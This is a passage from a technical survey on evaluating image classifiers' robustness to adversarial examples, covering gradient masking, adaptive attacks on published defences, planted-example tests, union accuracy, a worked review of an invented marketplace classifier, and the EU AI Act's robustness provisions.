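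Several kinds of training do better than plain l_p training on these benchmarks, though some of the published gains are smaller than they first appear. Kang and colleagues tested PixMix and the Meta Noise Generator (MNG) on the CIFAR-10 version of ImageNet-UA. PixMix blends training images with complex pictures such as fractals, and MNG learns what noise to train on so that the network resists several l_p attacks at once.

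| Training on CIFAR-10 | Unaltered images | UA2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.8% | 7.4% |
| PixMix alone | 95.1% | 15.0% |
| l_infinity, 8/255 | 84.3% | 41.4% |
| l_infinity, 8/255, with PixMix | 87.1% | 47.4% |
| l_2, budget 1 | 82.3% | 45.8% |
| MNG | 88.9% | 51.1% |
| l_infinity, 4/255, on generated images | 92.4% | 51.5% |
| l_2, budget 0.5, on generated images | 95.2% | 51.2% |

Adding PixMix to l_infinity training raised UA2 by six points and accuracy on unaltered images by almost three, with no trade-off between the two. MNG scores 51.1%, about five points above the best l_p-trained network in the paper's tables, which scores 45.8%. The paper's text reports a larger gain over the best l_p baseline, from 21.4% to 51.1%, but 21.4% is the score of one weak l_2-trained network. Two other l_p-trained networks in the tables score 39.8% and 41.5%.

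The networks in the last two rows further weaken the case for special methods. They were trained with ordinary l_p training, but on a collection of artificial CIFAR-10 images about a thousand times larger than the original dataset. They match MNG's UA2 and classify more unaltered images correctly. No network in this comparison combines MNG with the larger dataset, though the combination might do better than either alone.

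Perceptual adversarial training, which relies on a distance like LPIPS, did slightly better than l_p training on a subset of 100 ImageNet classes. A ResNet-50 trained this way had a UA2 of 26.2%. For the best l_p-trained network, Kang and colleagues report 22.6% in their text but 25.0% in their table, and the second figure would reduce the gain to about one point. Adding variation regularisation, a penalty for large variation in the network's high-level features, raised UA2 to 29.5% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 75.0% to 69.4%. These scores are not comparable with the CIFAR-10 ones, because the task is harder and the budgets differ.

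#### TaFD

A more recent defence trains separate parts of the network for different kinds of attack. Xie, He and Fang (2026) argue in *TaFD* that robustness to colour changes and robustness to l_p noise pull a network in different directions. Suppose the evidence for the correct class lies in the direction (3, 4), where the first component represents colour, and the network's gradient must have a dot product of at least 20 with that vector. The shortest such gradient is (2.4, 3.2), which has length 4. If the network ignores colour, the gradient's first component must be zero, so the shortest option is (0, 5), which has length 5. A small l_2 change can raise the loss by about its budget times the gradient's length, so ignoring colour makes this network 25% more sensitive to l_2 noise. The argument covers only very small changes, and it compares the best possible gradients, which a trained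 network may not have.

TaFD uses a small classifier to predict which group of attacks an image comes from. The main network then splits its internal signals into frequency bands and sends them to the part of the network trained for that group. Noise from l_p attacks lies mostly in the high frequencies and colour shifts mostly in the low ones, which makes the groups easier to tell apart.

On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-34 with TaFD averaged 60.2% accuracy over two l_p attacks and five colour attacks, compared with 54.7% for a network that Xie and colleagues trained on the average loss over the same attacks. It classified 93.7% of unaltered images correctly. Its lowest accuracy was 34.4%, under l_infinity attacks at 8/255, so its union accuracy can't be higher than that. Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network, trained only against l_infinity attacks, has a robust accuracy of 44.04% on RobustBench. On CIFAR-100,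 TaFD averaged 31.9%, compared with 25.6% for the two runners-up. On one of the six combinations of dataset and network, TaFD came third with 12.2%, behind MNG with 14.1% and training on the average loss with 13.5%.

Tests on CIFAR-100 suggest that the separate parts matter more than the frequencies. Removing the classifier that sorts images into groups lowered the average from 31.9% to 26.0%, while removing the frequency bands but keeping the sorting lowered it to 29.4%.

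The high colour scores should be read with some caution. Xie and colleagues ran the l_p attacks for 100 steps in the evaluation but left the colour attacks at their training setting of ten steps, so a longer search might find more errors. They also tried an adaptive attack that aims to mislead the sorting classifier as well as cause wrong labels. It often misled the classifier, but no attack became more effective at causing wrong labels. They attribute this partly to a conflict between the two aims, so an attacker who combined them better might cause more wrong labels.

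TaFD's developers trained on every type of attack in the test, so in Dai and colleagues' terms they had full knowledge. When they added warps and a generative attack to the comparison, they also added them to the training. The 60.2% therefore measures how well one network handles many known attacks, and it can't be compared with a UA2 score, which measures resistance to attacks outside the training.

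### The value of a test that most defences fail

The batteries may be too hard for their worst-case scores to be informative, since even the best networks lose most of their accuracy. The three ResNet-50 networks in the ImageNet table have worst results of 0.0%, 0.3% and 0.7%, and these differences are too small to justify choosing one defence over another.

The averages separate the same networks well, at 1.6%, 13.9% and 10.0%. The attacks' random starting points have little effect on them. When Kang and colleagues repeated the evaluation of two networks with five random seeds, the standard deviations of UA2 were 0.1 and 0.04 percentage points. People correctly labeled 91.2% of the attacked images on average, so a high score is possible.

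A low worst-case score also limits what a developer can truthfully claim. ConvNeXt-base's developers can report 58.0% accuracy under PGD at 4/255, but they cannot add that the network generally withstands changes that leave the object recognisable, because coloured polygons reduce its accuracy to 2.5%. That limit applies even if every competing network fails too.

A test that defences pass easily is less useful for ranking them and for finding their weaknesses. Qin and Uesato's entry scored 100% on every attack in the bird-or-bicycle warm-up, so a better defence could not score higher, and the results could not show what would break the entry.

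## When a structured attack is too weak to tell

A classifier may stay accurate under attack because it is robust or because the attack did a poor job of searching for adversarial examples. Poor searches have inflated measured accuracy under both l_p and structured attacks, sometimes by more than 60 percentage points.

### Gradient masking and its warning signs

Gradient masking can make a search fail even though adversarial examples exist. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 16 before the network classifies the image. Pixels of 100 and 101 both become 96, so the gradient is zero and PGD fails because it has no direction to follow. But raising the pixel from 100 to 105, a change of 5 levels that is well within the usual budget of 8, raises the rounded value by 16 levels, from 96 to 112.

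Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference, all of which claimed to withstand attackers with full access. Seven relied on masking that followed directly from their design. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partially, without exceeding the budgets that the defenders had set. They distinguish three causes, each with its own remedy:

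- *Shattered gradients* are missing or wrong, as with rounding. The attacker can approximate them with BPDA, as Yang and colleagues did for ME-Net.
- *Stochastic gradients* vary because the defence makes random choices. The attacker averages the gradient over many such choices, a technique called expectation over transformation, or EOT.
- *Vanishing or exploding gradients* arise when a defence feeds a network's output back into it many times. The attacker searches only among images that this loop would leave unchanged, so the gradient can bypass it.

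Athalye and colleagues also list five signs of masking:

| Sign | Why a good search would not produce it |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats a many-step one | Extra steps should only help |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box one | The white-box attacker can do everything the black-box attacker can |
| Accuracy stays above zero at an unlimited budget | The attacker could swap in a picture of something else |
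| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses | The gradient should lead to them |
| A much larger budget barely lowers accuracy | The larger set contains many more changes |

The checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends doubling the number of attack steps and confirming that accuracy stays the same. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, white-box attacks generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, while black-box attacks may need more than 100,000 queries. The checklist also recommends trying any new attack on a deliberately broken model, because it is easy to design an attack that never works.

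Passing these tests doesn't rule out masking. According to the checklist, some completely ineffective defences probably satisfy every item on it. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) makes the same objection to the five signs, which other researchers had begun to treat as a sufficient test for defences that inject random noise.

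Structured attacks can produce the same signs even when no defence is hiding the gradients. Tripling the radius barely helped Kazemi and colleagues' PGD in the nuclear ball, and Engstrom and colleagues' gradient search did worse than ten random guesses, even on networks with ordinary training. These signs show that the search failed, but not why.

The unlimited-budget test needs more care because the expected accuracy depends on the attack. A nuclear ball of unlimited radius contains every image, so accuracy should fall to zero. An unlimited colour map can turn every colour into the same grey, so no classifier should do better than guessing. But a dog rotated to any angle is still a dog, so high accuracy under unlimited rotation is not suspicious.

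### How ME-Net failed

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined thirteen defences from leading conferences. Nearly all the developers had tried their own adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues got substantially lower accuracies for every defence. One was ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and rebuilds the image before classifying it.

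Yang and colleagues had approximated the gradient of the rebuilding step but had not averaged it over the random deletions. They had instead restarted the attack several times, which doesn't solve the problem because every run still bases each step on a single random choice of pixels to delete. Suppose the gradient for one pixel is 3, −5, 4 and 2 under four different choices. The average is 1, so the attacker should brighten the pixel, but a step based only on the second choice darkens it.

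Tramèr and colleagues tested a version of ME-Net that rebuilds images by discarding small singular values, and later the nuclear-norm version. They averaged the gradient over 40 random choices at every step and kept the original l_infinity budget of 8/255.

| ME-Net version | One random choice per step | Average over 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Singular-value | 35% | 15% |
| Singular-value, with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
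| Nuclear-norm | – | 13% |

The same network reaches over 40% with adversarial training alone, so adding ME-Net made it less robust, probably because the adversarial training used the weak attack and the network never learned to resist a better one. Some of the 15% that remained for the version without adversarial training may be real robustness. When Tramèr and colleagues removed the deleting and rebuilding steps and attacked the bare network, they could not get its accuracy below 10%, apparently because training on rebuilt images had made it slightly robust.

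All these changes lie inside the l_infinity ball that Yang and colleagues had chosen, so finding them required a better search, not a new kind of perturbation. Their own low-rank attack, which restricts the gradient to a few simple patterns, had done worse than ordinary PGD. An evaluator who added that attack to a set of tests would have gained unwarranted confidence in ME-Net.

Another of the thirteen defences shows how much an attack's settings alone can matter. It combines several networks trained to make diverse predictions, and its developers had run several very similar attacks for only ten steps each. Under PGD with an l_infinity budget of 0.01, the defence kept 48% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, and accuracy fell to 26%. It fell to 10% with 250 steps, and to 7% with three attempts per image. A different attack on the remaining images reduced accuracy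 to zero.

### The first Wasserstein attack

Structured attacks have had the same fault. Wong and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network looked robust against their Wasserstein attack, which moves brightness between nearby pixels. Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020) attacked the same network again in *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*. The budgets below are radii multiplied by the number of pixels.

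| Budget | 5 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original attack | 82% | 82% | 82% | 82% | 81% | 77% |
| Accuracy, improved attack | 76% | 58% | 35% | 20% | 9% | 0% |

The top row alone should have raised suspicion, because a budget 200 times larger lowered accuracy by only five points. Hu and colleagues found that the original attack often used less than half its budget. It took small steps and, like l_infinity PGD, used only the sign of each pixel's gradient. At a budget of 100, larger steps alone lowered accuracy from 82% to 55%, and making the steps proportional to the gradient lowered it further, to 20%.

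Wu, Wang and Yu (2020), in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, traced the weakness to the projection. Wong and colleagues had approximated it by adding a term that favours spreading the moved brightness widely. To test the approximation, Wu and colleagues took two random vectors at a Wasserstein distance of 0.797 and projected one onto a ball of radius 0.5 around the other. The projected point should have been on the edge, at a distance of 0.5, but its distance was between 0.267 and 0.437, depending on the settings. With a radius of 1, the point was already inside the ball and should not have moved, but the projection pulled it in to between 0.356 and 0.555. In an attack with small steps, this pull cancels the progress of each step and keeps the search near the original image.

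Wu and colleagues replaced the approximation with an exact projection. At a radius of 0.005, which is enough to move 0.5% of an image's brightness by one pixel, the old attack left a CIFAR-10 network with 85.7% accuracy at its published settings and 65.6% at the best settings they found. The exact version reduced accuracy to 3.4%. On 100 ImageNet images, accuracy fell from 38.1% to 7%.

Because the search was poor, people had also misjudged what Wasserstein changes look like. Wong and colleagues had noticed that the changes followed the shapes in the picture. Wu and colleagues reproduced this effect by making their own approximation cruder. Their accurate attacks moved only a few pixels. Training on the old attack also produced less robust networks, which kept 41.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under all three attacks, compared with 56.8% for networks trained on the faster of the two new attacks.

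#### Errors in the other direction

A faulty attack can also make a defence look too weak. Wong and colleagues' definition of the Wasserstein distance rescaled every image to the same total brightness, so dimming an image counted as no change. When Hu and colleagues divided the brightness of MNIST digits by 30, the supposedly robust network misclassified 86% of them, even though the distance was still zero. They therefore required the total brightness to stay the same.

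Clipping pixel values to the valid range after the projection had done little harm while the attack stayed near the centre of the ball. But once Hu and colleagues' stronger attack reached the edge, clipping put the images over budget by 50% on average, and in some cases by more than 200%. They solved this by including the pixel limits in the projection.

With other attacks, clipping at the end instead makes the attack weaker. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, limited how much an l_1 attack could change any single pixel value. Enforcing the limit at every step kept the attack's success rate up to 88 percentage points higher than clipping the finished change did, because the attacker could use elsewhere the budget that clipping would have removed. Kazemi and colleagues' nuclear attack also clips only at the end, so it may be weaker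 than it needs to be.

Another sign of a poor search is that an attack succeeds more often when a limit is added. In Shirian and colleagues' results for one ImageNet network, an l_1 attack succeeded 63.50% of the time without the limit and 67.25% with a limit of 4/255. Every change that obeys the limit was also available without it, so the unrestricted search must have missed some successful changes. An evaluator can make the same comparison for a structured attack, for instance by checking whether a warp limited to part of the image ever beats a warp of the whole image.

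### Low-frequency changes and diffusion purifiers

Both a better search and a structured change seem to help the attacker against diffusion purifiers such as DiffPure. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) attribute the apparent robustness of these defences to inaccurate gradients and to testing only one random purification of each attacked image.

The gradient is hard to compute because the purifier runs a large network dozens of times. BPDA often treats a clean-up step as if it left the image unchanged, which is roughly true of blurring or JPEG compression. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) shows that diffusion purifiers noticeably alter even clean images, so the approximation works much worse for them. *ADBM* (2024) instead computes the full gradient, recalculating intermediate results when memory runs short, and averages it over many random runs.

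Averaging, which broke ME-Net, can fail here. If brightening a pixel helps fool half of the random runs and darkening it helps fool the other half, the average gradient may be close to zero, although following either half would fool some of the runs. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) therefore concentrate the attack in *DiffHammer* on the purifications that are easiest to fool. They also object to scoring a random defence on a single run. Suppose an altered image fools the purifier in 20% of runs. A single run will usually classify it correctly, but an attacker who can submit it ten times has an 89% chance of success ($1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$). Kassis and colleagues conclude that purification "collapses" once evaluators account for randomness and repeated submissions.

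Kassis and colleagues also developed an attack that makes low-frequency changes, which vary slowly across the image like soft shadows. It uses measures of perceptual similarity such as LPIPS instead of an l_p budget. According to *TARO* (2026), such changes are hard for a purifier to remove because they resemble natural image content. In its tests on CIFAR-10, two standard purifiers had 0.0% accuracy under this attack, while two newer ones, AAOpt and TARO itself, had 85.41% and 90.10%.

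The two zero scores are good evidence that the standard purifiers are not robust to smooth changes. They don't show how much of the damage came from the smoothness, because the attacker could also exceed the usual l_p budgets. The high scores of the newer purifiers are less certain. TARO purifies images by optimisation, which often makes standard attacks fail. Its accuracy was 94.7% on low-frequency images made to attack one of the standard purifiers, and less than five points lower when TARO was attacked directly. We would expect such a small difference if TARO were robust, but also if the direct attack had poor gradients.

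### Planting an adversarial example

An evaluator can test an attack directly by giving it a classifier that certainly has an adversarial example. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, do this separately for each test image:

1. Draw random altered versions of the image, some well inside the allowed ball and some on its edge.
2. Pass them all through the defended network, but stop before its last layer.
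3. Train a new last layer to answer 0 for the original and the inner images and 1 for the edge images. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip this test image.
4. Run the original attack, with its original settings, on this two-class network. Every edge image is an adversarial example, so a good attack should find one.
5. Try about as many random changes as the attack makes queries, to see how easy the task is.

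An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the test images and does clearly better than random search. An attack that fails can't provide good evidence that the defence is strong, though its failure doesn't prove that the defence is weak.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defences, all designed to resist l_infinity attacks, and the original evaluations of eleven failed it. (Tramèr and colleagues also studied thirteen defences, but the two sets only partly overlap.) Other researchers had not yet broken two of the thirteen. For one of these, the original attack found the planted examples only 4% of the time. The evaluation code had let the network's normalisation statistics change while the attack ran. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed this and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack found every planted example, and the defence's accuracy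 fell from 60.15% to 1% or less. The other was a detector, which its developers' attack had ignored. An attack aimed at both the classifier and the detector lowered its accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

Two faulty evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack tried to change the network's current answer instead of moving it away from the true label, so it sometimes corrected a mistake. The test couldn't reveal this flaw because the two-class network never makes a mistake on an unaltered image. In the other, the test was too easy because random search succeeded more than 75% of the time. An evaluator can make the test harder by adding inner images or by placing the boundary between the two answers closer to the edge images, but if it becomes too hard, even a good attack will fail.

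#### Planting examples for structured attacks

For a structured attack, the evaluator has to plant the example in the attack's own perturbation set. In an attack that adjusts JPEG weights, the inner images could use up to half the allowed change in each weight and the edge images the full amount. For the nuclear attack, random rank-one patterns with the maximum norm would serve as edge images. For attacks that have only a penalty or a guidance scale, the evaluator would also have to choose a budget to define the edge.

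Edge images need to be made without the attack's own projection code. Wong and colleagues' projection pulled images towards the centre of the ball, so it would have planted examples in the region their attack already searched, and the attack might have passed the test. Planted examples that used the full budget would probably have exposed the flaw.

An evaluator learns little from the test about attacks with few settings. If the only settings are an angle and two shifts, random search may find the planted example too easily, and a fine grid already covers the possibilities.

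### Monitoring the search

The planted-example test requires a new last layer for every image. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), by Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, presents a method that takes less computation. According to Zimmermann and colleagues, the method measures a gradient attack while it runs and checks for problems such as vanishing gradients. This can help locate a fault, but an attack with normal measurements may still be too weak.

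An evaluator would have to make such measurements on a structured attack's settings instead of on the pixels. If the attacker can only change the brightness of a whole patch, the pixel gradients can be large but cancel out, and a check on the pixels would miss the problem. It would also help to record how much of its budget the attack uses, since this would have revealed the flaw in the first Wasserstein attack. For a search without gradients, such as the one behind the rain attack, the evaluator could check whether the loss still rises when the search tries more candidates.

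Comparing many attacks gives another estimate of search quality. Scionis and colleagues point out that a high score under a fixed ensemble such as AutoAttack may reflect a strong defence or a weak attack, and that the ensemble provides no way to determine which. They run a large pool of attacks that search for the smallest change that fools the network, and keep the smallest change any of them finds for each image. They call the resulting accuracy curve the attack frontier.

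Suppose the smallest known changes for three images have sizes of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and one attack needs 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The frontier reaches zero accuracy at 0.6. Up to that size, the area under the accuracy curve is 0.4 for the frontier and about 0.433 for the attack. Scionis and colleagues rate the attack by comparing how much area each removes from the full rectangle of 0.6:

$$\frac{0.6 - 0.433}{0.6 - 0.4} \approx 0.83.$$

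An attack that matches the frontier everywhere scores 1. They used this measure to build ensembles of attacks within a fixed number of queries, counting each forward or backward pass as one. On 13 defences not used to build the ensembles, the l_2 ensemble did at least as well as AutoAttack on 12 with 4,000 queries, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566. In l_infinity, the ensembles did at least as well on up to 10 of the 13. In l_1, the number rose from 8 with 4,000 queries to all 13 with 12,000, so the smaller ensemble had missed changes that a longer search could find.

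The frontier depends on which attacks are in the pool, so the best attack still scores 1 even if gradient masking stops all of them. Scionis and colleagues' ensembles cover only l_p norms, but an evaluator could build a similar frontier for one structured family, for example by running gradient, random and evolutionary searches over the same set of warps. A single frontier for warps and fog together would make little sense, because their budgets have different units.

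### Fixed batteries and adaptive attacks

A fixed battery of attacks is good at exposing overly broad claims. For example, the l_infinity-trained networks that Kazemi and colleagues tested did far worse under the larger nuclear attack than under PGD. Improving the l_infinity attack could not have revealed that weakness, because an l_infinity attack stays within its ball.

Adaptive attacks expose defences that, like ME-Net, only obstruct the attack's search. A fixed battery of attacks may fail to expose them, however many kinds of perturbation it includes. Tramèr and colleagues argue that for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. Brown and colleagues' deliberately weak contest entry stopped two attacks using only noise and rounding. AutoAttack only partially defeated two of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely. Tramèr and colleagues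 recommend using earlier attacks, including adaptive ones made for other defences, "only as a useful sanity check".

A low score from a battery is therefore more reliable than a high one. If the altered images are within budget and people still recognise them, the classifier's errors are real, even if the search was crude. A high score means little for a defence that makes random choices, rounds its inputs or processes an image repeatedly, unless the evaluator has adapted the structured attacks to it. Standard settings may not be enough even for a defence without these components, since the network on which the first Wasserstein attack failed so badly had only adversarial training.

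## Using the check before a robustness claim is accepted

A paper's reviewer or a product's buyer can use structured attacks to test a robustness claim before relying on it. The outcome depends on both the attacks and the wording of the claim, so the first and last steps of the procedure deal with the claim itself.

1. Write down the claim and its threat model: which inputs and changes it covers, up to what budget, and what the attacker knows. Decide in advance what accuracy would support it.
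2. List what attackers of this particular system could do to an input, and choose attack families to match.
3. Set budgets for each family at which people still recognise the true label.
4. Run every attack on an undefended model first, and repair or replace any attack that does little damage there.
5. Run the battery on the defended model. For each image and each attack, record whether the classifier was right.
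6. Design adaptive attacks for the defence and run them on the images that survived the battery.
7. Report the accuracy under every family, the lowest of these accuracies, and the union accuracy.
8. Narrow the claim to the changes, budgets and accuracy that the results support.

### Choosing and checking the attacks

Which attack families to test depends mainly on how inputs reach the system. An attacker who uploads a file can change any pixel, so l_p noise, warps and colour maps are all realistic. One in front of a camera can't set pixel values but can turn an object, change the lighting or hold up a printed patch.

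The draft standard ISO/IEC 24029-3 (ISO, 2025) describes two ways to list possible changes. Developers can break down the setting in which the system will operate, for example into weather, lighting and road conditions for a self-driving car. Or they can start from failures in actual use and look for kinds of change that nobody had thought of. For a security test, the second method should include past attempts at evasion, such as blurred and cropped logos on phishing pages.

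A long list of attacks may still contain little variety. Puccetti and colleagues described each attacked image with twelve measurements (four norms and eight measures of image quality) and used them to predict a detector's response correctly about 94% of the time. They also found that attacks with similar measurements tended to get similar responses. They suggest sorting attacks into groups and testing a defence on representatives of each. All ten of their attacks add noise to pixels, so it is unclear whether the same measurements would work for grouping warps and colour maps.

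Testing an undefended model first gives a baseline for the later scores. Suppose a defended classifier keeps 70% accuracy under a warp. If an undefended one keeps 10%, the defence probably helps. If it keeps 72%, either the warp is harmless at that budget or the search is poor, and the 70% is not evidence that the defence works. The reviewer should try another search before dropping that family of attacks, since a grid search may succeed where a gradient search fails, as it did with Engstrom and colleagues' rotations.

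An attack that works on the undefended model may still fail on the defended one because of gradient masking. A planted adversarial example can reveal some of these failures. AutoAttack also warns when its results look unreliable. Croce and colleagues describe a model for which Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowered accuracy by more than 10% after the gradient attacks had finished. When they ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. A reviewer can make the same comparison for a structured attack by trying random settings on the images that the gradient search failed to break.

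Too short a search can also make a model look more robust than it is. Tekwani and Parmar (2022), in *Critical Checkpoints for Evaluating Defence Models Against Adversarial Attack and Robustness*, reprint results for four models attacked with up to a million steps. One model's accuracy was 91.7% after 100 steps, 51.5% after 1,000 and 7.6% after a million. Another model's accuracy fell to 24.4% within 1,000 steps and was the same after a million. A reviewer cannot know in advance which kind of model is under test, so they should keep lengthening the search until accuracy stops falling.

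Adaptive attacks usually require the network's parameters and the defence's code. If a vendor refuses to provide them, the reviewer can only send queries, and the claim should cover only attackers with the same limited access. It is also safer for the reviewer to run the tests than to accept the vendor's figures. RobustBench repeats the standard evaluation for every model it lists.

### An invented example

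In this invented example, a company sells a classifier that recognises banned goods in photographs people upload to an online marketplace. The company claims the classifier is "robust to adversarial manipulation" and cites its accuracy under AutoAttack with an l_infinity budget of 4/255.

Dishonest sellers control the whole image file, and their edits can be visible as long as customers still recognise the goods. The reviewer therefore tests the classifier on 1,000 photographs using warps and colour maps as well as AutoAttack, and sets the warp and colour budgets so that people can still recognise the goods. The classifier gets 900 of the photographs right before any attack.

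| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack, l_infinity, 4/255 | 55% |
| Warp | 48% |
| Colour map | 40% |

Given only the three scores, union accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 40%. It can't exceed 40% because the classifier is wrong on 60% of the photographs under the colour map alone. It could be as low as 0% because the classifier is wrong on 450, 520 and 600 photographs under the three attacks, and these 1,570 errors are enough to include every photograph at least once.

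Multiplying the accuracies under each attack, which gives 10.6%, would not safely estimate the union accuracy, because photographs that are difficult under one attack are often difficult under another. For Tramèr and Boneh's MNIST network trained on the average loss, multiplying the three accuracies gives 24.1%, but the measured union accuracy was 49.9%.

The reviewer has to count, photograph by photograph:

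| The classifier is right under | Photographs |
|---|---|
| All three attacks | 290 |
| AutoAttack and warp only | 90 |
| AutoAttack and colour map only | 60 |
| Warp and colour map only | 30 |
| AutoAttack only | 110 |
| Warp only | 70 |
| Colour map only | 20 |
| None of the attacks | 330 |

Union accuracy is therefore 29%, about half the figure the company advertised.

These results also depend on which 1,000 photographs the reviewer happened to draw. For an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ randomly chosen images, the usual 95% margin is

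$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With $p = 0.4$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the margin is about 3 percentage points either way. With only 100 photographs, it would be almost 10. The margin doesn't account for error from a poor search.

The reviewer then finds that the classifier converts every upload to JPEG, which blocks gradients. The reviewer replaces the conversion with a differentiable approximation and reruns the three attacks on the 290 survivors. They fool the classifier on 70 more, which lowers the union accuracy to 22%, with a margin of 2.6 points. The three separate scores are now also out of date, and updating them would require running the new attacks on all 900 photographs that the classifier originally got right.

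If the marketplace had required a union accuracy of at least 20%, this result would be inconclusive, since 22% minus the margin is 19.4%. Testing 4,000 photographs would halve the margin.

The company can't keep its original claim. It could truthfully write that the classifier kept 22% accuracy on 1,000 product photographs when an attacker with full access could use l_infinity changes of up to 4/255, a warp or a colour map, one at a time and within the tested budgets. The words "one at a time" are necessary because the reviewer did not test combinations.

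### What the check costs

The simplest way to measure an attack's computation is to count passes through the network, forward or backward. AutoAttack needed up to 7,566 passes per image in Scionis and colleagues' l_2 tests. If the same maximum holds for l_infinity, AutoAttack would need at most about 6.8 million passes for the 900 photographs in the example.

A gradient attack on a warp or colour map uses two passes per step, one forward and one backward. With 100 steps, five random starts and three budgets, that comes to 3,000 passes per image, or 2.7 million for 900 photographs. The two structured families together would add at most 5.4 million passes, about 80% of the number AutoAttack uses. A grid search over 775 rotations and shifts would add only 0.7 million.

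If the reviewer needs only union accuracy, the attacks can run in sequence on the surviving images, as in AutoAttack. The whole battery then costs less than that upper limit for AutoAttack alone:

| Order | Photographs tested | Passes at most |
|---|---|---|
| Colour map | 900 | 2.7 million |
| Warp | 400 | 1.2 million |
| AutoAttack | 320 | 2.4 million |
| Total | | 6.3 million |

Running all three attacks on all 900 photographs would take up to 12.2 million passes. The order that takes fewer passes doesn't give the separate accuracies under the warp and AutoAttack that the seventh step of the procedure requires, so it is best suited to a quick first test.

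Adaptive attacks vary much more in how much computation they need. If a defence makes random choices and the attacker averages the gradient over 40 of them, each step takes 80 passes (40 forward and 40 backward), so 100 steps on each of the 290 surviving images take 2.3 million. A search of a million steps per image would take 20 million passes for ten images, so it is practical only on a small sample.

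Counting passes leaves out other costs. A diffusion attack also runs its own large network many times per image. People have to check the labels, and someone who understands the defence has to design the adaptive attacks. For a classifier of ordinary size, that expert's time will probably cost more than all the computation.

### Objections to the check

Developers who claimed only l_p robustness may reasonably object that a failure outside the l_p ball does not refute their claim. Croce and colleagues report that Nicholas Carlini criticised DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark, for testing defences under threat models different from those used in training and for using excessively large perturbations. RobustBench avoids the first problem by matching its threat models to the ones the developers trained for. A reviewer of a research paper should do the same before calling a defence broken.

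A claim that a product is safe to use covers much more than an l_p ball. Attackers are not bound by the developer's threat model, so a buyer needs to know how the product performs under the changes they can make. In the invented example, a failure under the colour map refutes "robust to adversarial manipulation" but not a claim about l_infinity changes of up to 4/255. The reviewer should therefore report whether each failure lies inside or outside the written claim. Carlini also criticised DEEPSEC for reporting average instead of worst-case performance over several attacks, which supports using union accuracy.

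A second objection is that a public battery of attacks soon becomes a training target. Developers can train on the listed attacks, as TaFD's developers did with the attacks in their own comparison, and raise their scores without making the classifier more robust to anything else. The score then no longer indicates how well the classifier would perform under a change its developers had not seen.

Reviewers can keep some attacks secret and replace them regularly, but this only partly prevents vendors from training to pass the check. A secret fog attack may resemble the public one so closely that training on the public one is enough to pass. Secrecy also ends once a vendor learns the results and submits an improved version. A vendor who does not know the attack cannot check whether the reviewer ran it correctly, so the reviewer should publish it after the decision and use a different one next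 time.

Repeated submissions can raise a score by luck alone. Suppose a vendor submits 20 versions of a classifier, all with a true union accuracy of 29%, and the reviewer tests each on a fresh sample of 1,000 images. The highest of the 20 scores will average nearly 32%. Limiting submissions or running a final test of the chosen version on new images would reduce this effect.

Adaptive attacks are a better remedy, because the reviewer designs them after seeing the defence. RobustBench accepts them partly to stop developers from tailoring defences to AutoAttack. Attacks can also become too specialised. Croce and colleagues warn that researchers had tested new attacks so often on the same two families of defended models that some attacks may already overfit to them. A new structured attack should therefore work on several different defences before reviewers add it to a battery.

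The third objection is that people may mistake a pass for proof of robustness. However carefully a reviewer words the result, a vendor may shorten it to "proven robust" in a sales brochure. A better wording is "not refuted by these attacks", followed by the list of attacks, their budgets, how long the searches ran and the date. A percentage also helps, because "22% accuracy under attack" is harder to mistake for a guarantee than "passed".

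The draft ISO standard encourages the shorter form. When the failure rate is below a threshold, "the AI system shall be considered robust along that property", and a reader can easily overlook the last three words. The standard does require organisations to set the threshold before the test, which prevents them from adjusting it to fit the result.

A classifier that withstands the battery on all 1,000 randomly chosen images could still fail against the same battery on up to about 0.3% of similar images, at the usual 95% confidence level. For a service that receives a million images a day, that is up to about 3,000 images daily.

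### What laws and standards require

The European Union's AI Act covers adversarial examples, but only for high-risk AI systems. *Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires these systems to be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The article does not specify a norm, attack or minimum score. It requires providers to declare accuracy in the instructions for use, but has no similar rule for accuracy under attack.

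This definition of an adversarial input sets no limit on its size, so it covers warped or recoloured photographs as well as l_infinity noise. A regulator could therefore argue that a provider who tested only l_p changes had ignored a known risk. But the article requires measures appropriate to the circumstances, so a provider could argue the opposite. The article also directs the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. Nolte and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find shortcomings in these provisions and aim to connect their legal terms with those of machine-learning research.

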